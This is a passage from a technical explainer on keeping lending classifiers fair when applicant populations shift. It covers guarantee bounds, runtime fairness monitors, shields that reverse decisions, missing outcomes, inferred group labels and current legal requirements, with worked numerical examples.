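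In simulated data where the two groups swapped base rates of 30% and 50%, the correction reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.106 to 0.020. Accuracy fell from 82.7% to about 81%, and the sum of the differences in error rates rose from 0.03 to about 0.15. Most of the benefit came from the new thresholds, since setting them on uncorrected scores reduced the gap to 0.023 with the same accuracy.

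On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the correction reduced accuracy more when the base rates were further apart. With base rates of 20% and 25%, it reduced the gap from 14.9 points to 0.4 and lowered accuracy by half a point. With base rates of 15% and 40%, it reduced the gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Asiaee and Aryan created these shifts by resampling records so that the assumption held, so the results don't show how well the method works when the assumption fails.

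### Guarantees for limited shifts

Chen and colleagues don't try to repair a classifier. They calculate how unfair a given one could become if the shift stays within a known limit. For changes in base rates with two groups, the result is

new gap ≤ old gap + B_A × |TPR_A − FPR_A| + B_B × |TPR_B − FPR_B|

where B_A and B_B are the largest changes in each group's base rate. If the lender knows that only group B's rate can change, and by at most 20 points, the limit is 0.077 + 0.20 × 0.385 = 0.154. The fall from 40% to 20% reaches this limit exactly. If both groups' rates could change by 20 points, the limit would be 0.231. The bound allows for changes in opposite directions, so it is too pessimistic when both groups move together.

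For covariate shift, each group adds

√(β × (1 − β) × V)

to the limit on the gap, where β is the group's old selection rate. V measures how unevenly the shift changes the frequency of different features. It is the variance, over the old population, of each feature combination's new frequency divided by its old one. In the factory example, V is 0.0525 and β is 0.36, so the bound adds 0.11, which is exactly how much the gap widened.

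Calculating a bound does not reduce accuracy, but a more accurate classifier can have a looser bound. A classifier that separates repayers from defaulters well has a large difference between its true and false positive rates, so a change in base rates can change its selection rate more. Chen and colleagues describe this as a direct trade-off between accuracy and guarantees that carry over to a new population.

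The lender also has to know which kind of shift to expect and how large it could be. On census data, where the assumptions held only approximately, the bound for changes over time overestimated the change in the demographic parity gap but had the right order of magnitude. On the same data, the bound for moves between states was useful only for some choices of threshold. If features and base rates shift separately, the lender can't simply add the two bounds.

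### Guarantees for changing group sizes

In 2022, Giguere and colleagues introduced Shifty, a family of algorithms for handling changes in demographic proportions. As *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) explains, Shifty extends the Seldonian safety test to a new population. The upper confidence limit then bounds unfairness among the new applicants instead of the old ones.

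The user must supply the new proportions, either exactly or as ranges. Suppose the lender in the example knows that men will make up between 40% and 60% of group B's applicants. Group B's selection rate will then be between 0.44 and 0.56. If group A's rate stays at 0.50, the gap could reach 0.06, and the lender has to add a margin for sampling error. The guarantee doesn't cover changes in how the men or women behave.

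Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, tried to reproduce the original paper's experiments. They summarise its claim as fairness without a loss of performance, given enough training data. With too little data, the more likely drawback is that the algorithm returns no classifier.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, cover a whole range of group sizes at once. They call a classifier fair if its overall selection rate stays the same whatever the mix of groups. If group A makes up a share π of applicants, the lender's original classifier approves

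0.36 + π × 0.24

of them. The slope is the demographic parity gap, so a classifier is perfectly stable in this sense exactly when it satisfies demographic parity. The gap itself doesn't change with the mix. An ordinary parity constraint that leaves a small gap therefore keeps that gap in every mix, but the overall selection rate can still drift by up to that amount.

Taturyan and colleagues also try to keep the overall rate near a target t, such as the rate of an unconstrained model. They train many models, each on data reweighted to represent a different mix of groups, and combine them in a weighted average. The software chooses the weights to keep prediction error low while limiting the average squared distance between the selection rate and t across mixes to some δ. For every mix in the chosen range, the distance from t is then at most

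(√δ + sampling error) × (1 + |π − mean of π|/standard deviation of π)

With δ = 0.0001 and mixes spread evenly between 10% and 90%, the limit is about 2.7 points at either end of that range, not counting sampling error. The rate is the average of the model's outputs, so applying a threshold can undo the guarantee, as with learned fair representations.

The lender doesn't need to know the future mix of groups or which group a new applicant belongs to, but the distribution of features and labels within each group must stay the same. When Taturyan and colleagues trained on California's census data and tested in 11 other states, their method stayed closer to the target rate than the alternatives did. It still drifted somewhat from the target, because the states differed in more than their racial mix.

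The method's loss of accuracy varied by dataset. On COMPAS, it had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than the reductions method and a post-processing method. On Adult, all methods were within half a point of each other for equal opportunity, but this one lost more accuracy than the others when it had to reach a small demographic parity gap. The stability comparisons favour this method because most of the others didn't aim for a fixed selection rate. A lender may not want one if new applicants really are more or less likely to repay than earlier ones.

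### Why no guarantee covers every shift

The earlier argument that no representation can guarantee demographic parity in every population also applies to a single classifier. The classifier will approve all of group A and nobody from group B in a population where everyone in group A resembles an applicant it approves and everyone in group B resembles one it refuses. If both groups include people who would repay, the true positive rate is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, so the classifier violates equalized odds as badly as it violates demographic parity.

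This argument applies to any training method, any amount of data and any classifier that ignores group membership. The only exceptions are classifiers that treat everyone identically, by approving everyone, refusing everyone or holding the same lottery for all. A useful guarantee therefore has to assume that some populations won't occur. The lender's past records can't show that this assumption will hold, so it has to come from knowledge of the economy, the law or the applicants.

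### When decisions change the population

Some shifts are a result of the lender's own decisions. Borrowers who repay build up their credit scores, while those who default damage them, so this year's loans affect next year's features. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* models one round of this process. If someone repays with probability ρ, the expected change in their score after getting a loan is

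c₊ × ρ + c₋ × (1 − ρ)

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the penalty for defaulting. People who are refused have no change on average. Suppose that repaying adds 50 points and defaulting takes away 100. The average change over group B's 400 applicants would be:

| Rule | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 96 | 48 | 0 |
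| Equalized-odds correction | 98.5 | 55.4 | −1.5 |
| Equal opportunity, with group B's threshold at 0.40 | 128 | 96 | −8 |

Both fairness methods leave group B with lower scores on average than the original classifier does, although they give it more loans. The equalized-odds correction also reduces group A's average gain from 12 points to 9. These results depend on the penalty for defaulting. If a default lowered a borrower's score by only 50 points, group B's average score would rise under all three rules, though still by the most under the original classifier.

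Requiring equal selection rates or equal true positive rates can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged. In some settings, requiring equal selection rates lowers the score when requiring equal true positive rates would not. Under a mild assumption, a lender that only maximises profit never lowers it. As a group's selection rate rises from zero, its average score first goes up, because the first loans go to the people most likely to repay. The score falls once loans reach people too likely to default.

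A fairness constraint is less likely to cause harm if the lender underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, because some of the extra loans then go to people who already deserved them. The model leaves out some harms of refusal, such as a business that never opens, though a modified version can include them. The model also assumes that people with the same score repay equally often in both groups, which isn't true of the lender's classifier.

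Applicants may also change their behaviour before they apply. Chen and colleagues model people just below a threshold who try to raise their score by up to m. If scores are initially spread evenly between 0 and 1, each group can add at most τ(1 − τ) × 2m/3 to the demographic parity gap, where τ is the group's threshold. With thresholds of 0.5 and m = 0.1, the two groups together add at most about 3 percentage points.

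*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* suggests a more direct approach than equalising rates for a lender that can predict how loans affect borrowers. The lender could choose the loans that raise the disadvantaged group's average score the most, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example with the 100-point penalty, a loan helps a borrower on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Nobody in group B has a chance that high, so no choice of loans in this example would raise the group's average.

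## How can fairness be checked while a classifier is in use?

A lender that can't rule out a change in its applicants can watch for one with a runtime monitor, a program that reads a classifier's decisions one at a time. After each decision, the monitor updates its estimate of a fairness metric and an interval around that estimate. It works without the classifier's code or a population model.

The gap in the decisions already made needs no interval, because the monitor can count them. The interval is for the underlying probabilities, which also apply to the next applicants if nothing changes. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, show that no monitor can estimate a long-run rate without assumptions, such as this one, about how the system behaves. For example, a system could refuse everyone for as long as the monitor has been watching, then start approving everyone.

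### Why an ordinary interval raises false alarms

Recalculating a 95% interval after every decision gives a monitor repeated chances to be wrong. If the classifier is fair and the lender recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after each equal-sized batch of applicants, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after 10 batches and 37% after 100.

In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a fair coin and a standard interval based on Hoeffding's inequality. They prove that the interval is right with at least 95% probability at any moment chosen in advance, but is certain to be wrong at some point if the tosses continue forever. They call a monitor with the first guarantee pointwise sound. A uniformly sound monitor has a 95% chance of never being wrong, which a lender needs if it will act on the first alarm.

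For a single rate estimated from t independent decisions, with δ = 0.05 for 95% confidence, the two margins are

pointwise: √(ln(2/δ)/(2t))

uniform: √(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln t/√6) + ln(2/δ))/t)

After 1,000 decisions these come to 0.043 and 0.094. The uniform margin is a little over twice as wide, so it takes about five times as many decisions to reach the same precision. (VeriFair's margin, which has the same property, would be 0.078.)

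Henzinger and colleagues monitor a gap between groups by pairing the first decision about group A with the first about group B, the second with the second, and so on. Each pair scores 1, 0 or −1, and the average score estimates the demographic parity gap. With the lender's 400 pairs, the uniform margin is 0.30, so the interval around the original classifier's gap of 0.24 still includes zero. It would typically exclude zero after about 1,500 applicants. Pairing leaves 200 of group A's decisions unused, and separate uniform intervals for the two groups would give a slightly smaller margin here, about 0.28. Pairing has a clearer advantage for metrics that combine many probabilities, where adding up separate margins quickly makes the combined margin too wide to be useful.

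### What the monitors assume

Henzinger and colleagues model the stream of applicants and decisions as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next event depend only on the current state. The monitor isn't given these probabilities, but the method assumes that they never change and that every state keeps recurring. It needs no further assumptions if the monitor has access to the full state. In simulated lending and college admissions, the monitor's intervals were centred on the true values, and each update took 13 to 54 millionths of a second.

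An outside auditor usually sees less, perhaps only each applicant's group and the decision. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) extends the approach to this case. The method also assumes that the system has settled into its long-run behaviour and doesn't move in a fixed cycle, and that the auditor knows an upper limit on its mixing time. The mixing time is roughly how long it takes for the system's starting state to stop affecting its behaviour.

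The mixing time matters because hidden conditions can persist. Cano and colleagues describe a system that switches between two coins, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. If it rarely switches, a monitor that treats the tosses as independent will report a bias with high confidence, even though heads and tails balance out in the long run. An auditor could make the same mistake about a lender whose approvals depend on a monthly budget the auditor can't see.

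For a metric based on single events, this protection requires 9 × τ times as many observations as the monitor would need if they were independent, where τ is the limit on the mixing time. In a lending simulation with 171 hidden states, the only limit available was about 170,590. Henzinger and colleagues ran the monitor for about 700 million steps. By then the estimate had nearly converged, but the interval still covered every possible value from −1 to 1. They calculate that the pointwise version would need about a trillion observations to reduce the error for demographic parity to 0.1. A bank with a million applications a day would need something like a thousand years to collect that many. The uniform version would need more than ten times as many observations as the pointwise one. A tighter limit on the mixing time helps a great deal. In a small artificial example, lowering the limit from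 205 steps to 7.5 made the intervals about five times narrower.

These simulations used unchanging systems, so they tested the monitors' arithmetic and speed but not how well the assumptions fit a real lender. A different monitor handles probabilities that drift, but it must be given the precise effect of each decision on them, which a lender would rarely know. It subtracts the accumulated drift from the data, estimates the starting probability, and adds the drift back.

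### Shields that change decisions

A fairness shield monitors decisions and can also reverse them. The simplest kind reverses a decision only if it would push a running metric outside its allowed range. Suppose the approval rate has to stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and a lender has approved 40 of 100 people. If the next decision is a refusal, the shield changes it to an approval, because a refusal would lower the rate to 40/101, which is below 0.4. Earlier shields, from 2025, instead guarantee that the metric meets its target at regular intervals, with as few expected reversals as possible.

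Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, make the intervention gradual. Their shield reverses a decision only if it would push the running gap away from a chosen point, and it does so with a probability ζ that rises as the gap grows. If the classifier's own gap is d, the running gap settles at a value μ below d when

ζ(μ) = (d − μ)/(1 + d)

For the lender, d is 0.24. To bring the gap to zero, the shield has to reverse 0.24/1.24, or 19%, of group A's approvals and the same share of group B's refusals. Both groups then have a selection rate of 48%. Out of every 1,000 applicants, about 70 people in group A lose a loan, including 56 who would have repaid it, and about 50 in group B gain one, including 37 who would default. Errors rise from 256 to 323. The shield doesn't use the scores, so it does worse than lowering group B's threshold to 0.40, which left a gap of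 4 points with 272 errors.

Cano and colleagues tested shields on classifiers for Adult, COMPAS and the German credit data, with 500 people in each run. The averages over 18 combinations of dataset, sensitive attribute and training method were:

| Shield | Final demographic parity gap | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Older shield, StaticFair | 0.036 | 23.5 |
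| Older shield, Dynamic | 0.072 | 5.9 |

The older shields had only a target of 0.15, while the energy shield also had to approach 0.075 in the long run. Dynamic had a larger gap but met its target with a quarter of the reversals.

The long-run result assumes that the classifier's approval probabilities are fixed. The shield can estimate them while running, but if they keep changing, it can guarantee only that the metric ends up within some range. The short-run guarantee is loose. With the lender's mix of groups and a long-run gap of zero, it takes about 13,000 applicants before the general formula puts the chance that the metric is more than 15 points off at a given moment below 5%. Cano and colleagues calculate the early risk exactly instead, which takes longer but gives much tighter figures.

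A shield also needs to know each applicant's group, so it raises the same legal problem as group thresholds, and it decides by lottery. An applicant's chances also depend on when they apply. If the lender refused too many people from group B in January, the shield favours group B's applicants in February but does nothing for the people refused in January. A shield can also hide a fault in the classifier by correcting its effects, so the lender should run its monitor on the classifier's original decisions as well as on the ones it sends out.

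### Outcomes the lender never sees

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, but Cano and colleagues note that research on fair lending usually assumes everyone's outcome becomes known. The original classifier approved 144 people in group B, and the lender can see that 96 of them repaid. To calculate the true positive rate, it also needs to know how many of the 256 people it refused would have repaid. The rate could be anywhere from 0.27 (96/352), if all of them would have, to 1, if none would have. The true rate is 0.60, but more data of the same kind won't narrow the range.

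The most reliable remedy is to approve a small random share of the people the classifier refuses. If the lender approves one in ten, it makes about 50 extra loans per 1,000 applicants and can count each outcome ten times, to represent all the refused applicants. This assumes only that the selection is random and that it doesn't change whether people repay. But about 36 of the 50 would default, and the estimate would still be rough. Group B would receive about 26 of these loans, so its true positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.80.

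A cheaper remedy is to predict the missing outcomes from those of similar people who got loans. This requires that people with the same recorded features repay equally often whether or not the lender approved them, and that the lender approved at least some people with each combination of features. Human loan officers tend to violate the first condition because they act on impressions they don't record. Automated classifiers with a fixed cutoff violate the second because, for example, a lender that refuses everyone without a steady job has no repayment records for such people.

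Lenders can also check whether applicants they refused repaid a loan from another lender. Using those records to judge the refusals assumes that the applicants would have treated the refused loan the same way, and that those who found another lender resemble those who didn't.

Without any of these, the lender can make a weaker assumption and report a range. If refused applicants repay no more often than approved ones in the same group, each group's true positive rate is at least its selection rate, which is 0.60 for group A and 0.36 for group B, and could be as high as 1. Demographic parity and predictive parity don't depend on the missing outcomes, so the lender can monitor them directly, although it can check predictive parity only once the loans come due.

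### Guessing people's groups

When nobody has recorded applicants' groups, lenders and regulators often guess them from surnames and addresses. Suppose the guess is right for 80% of people in each group, and the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions. The people labelled A then include 480 from group A and 80 from group B. The lender approved 57% of the people labelled A and 43% of those labelled B. The measured gap in approval rates is 0.14 instead of the true 0.24, because each label mixes the two groups.

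Mistakes in guessing people's groups can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose the guess and the classifier both rely on postcode. In group B, the lender approved 30% of the 320 people whose group was guessed correctly and 60% of the other 80. In group A, it approved 65% of the 480 guessed correctly and 40% of the other 120. The real selection rates are still 0.60 for group A and 0.36 for group B, and the guess is still right 80% of the time, but the measured gap is 0.32 instead of 0.24.

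If the lender knows how often the guess is wrong, it can correct for the mixing. In the first example, 86% of people labelled A belong to group A, as do 27% of those labelled B. Dividing the measured gap by the difference between these shares recovers 0.24. This works only if, within each group, the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions. In the second example, the same correction would give 0.54.

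Another option is to drop the labels and count each person partly in both groups, according to the probabilities. This method relies on a different assumption, that people with the same surname and address have the same chance of approval whatever their group. That assumption is false in the first example, where the method gives a gap of only 0.08.

It is safer to ask a random sample of applicants for their group and store the answers where decision-makers can't see them. The estimate is unbiased if those who answer are like those who don't. The sample is smaller, though, so the monitor takes longer to detect a change.

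### How long a change goes unnoticed

Suppose a software update reduces group B's selection rate from 36% to 31%, and the lender knows the old rate precisely. A single planned test would need about 700 applicants from group B for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A uniform monitor started at the update would typically need about 3,700. If 400 people from group B apply each month, the monitor would take about nine months to detect the drop. By then the lender would have refused about 185 people in group B whom it would have approved before the update.

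A monitor that averages over its whole history is even slower, because old decisions dilute the new ones. If it already included 10,000 applicants from group B before the update, it would need about 8,400 more to detect the change. The lender can restart the monitor regularly or use only recent decisions, but each estimate is then based on fewer people. Every restart also adds another chance of a false alarm, so the lender has to divide its 5% false-alarm limit among the restarts.

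Changes in the link between features and repayment are harder to detect because selection rates may not move. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, give some indication of how quickly a monitor might detect such changes, although they studied classifiers that answer only when confident enough, not fairness. They simulated a shift by turning some of the confident correct answers into errors. A monitor that obtained true labels for 5% of the traffic detected only 11.3% of a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes. A lender with three-year loans would also have to wait for the labels.

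### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the law requires much less than continuous monitoring with valid intervals. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take steps against them. Article 72 requires them to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life. Both duties start on 2 December 2027, and neither article specifies a fairness metric or a tolerance. New York City's Local Law 144 is more specific but covers only hiring and promotion. Employers may use an automated tool for these decisions only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and they publish a summary of the results. The audit compares selection rates, or rates of above-median scores, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations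 of these. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio between groups' rates.
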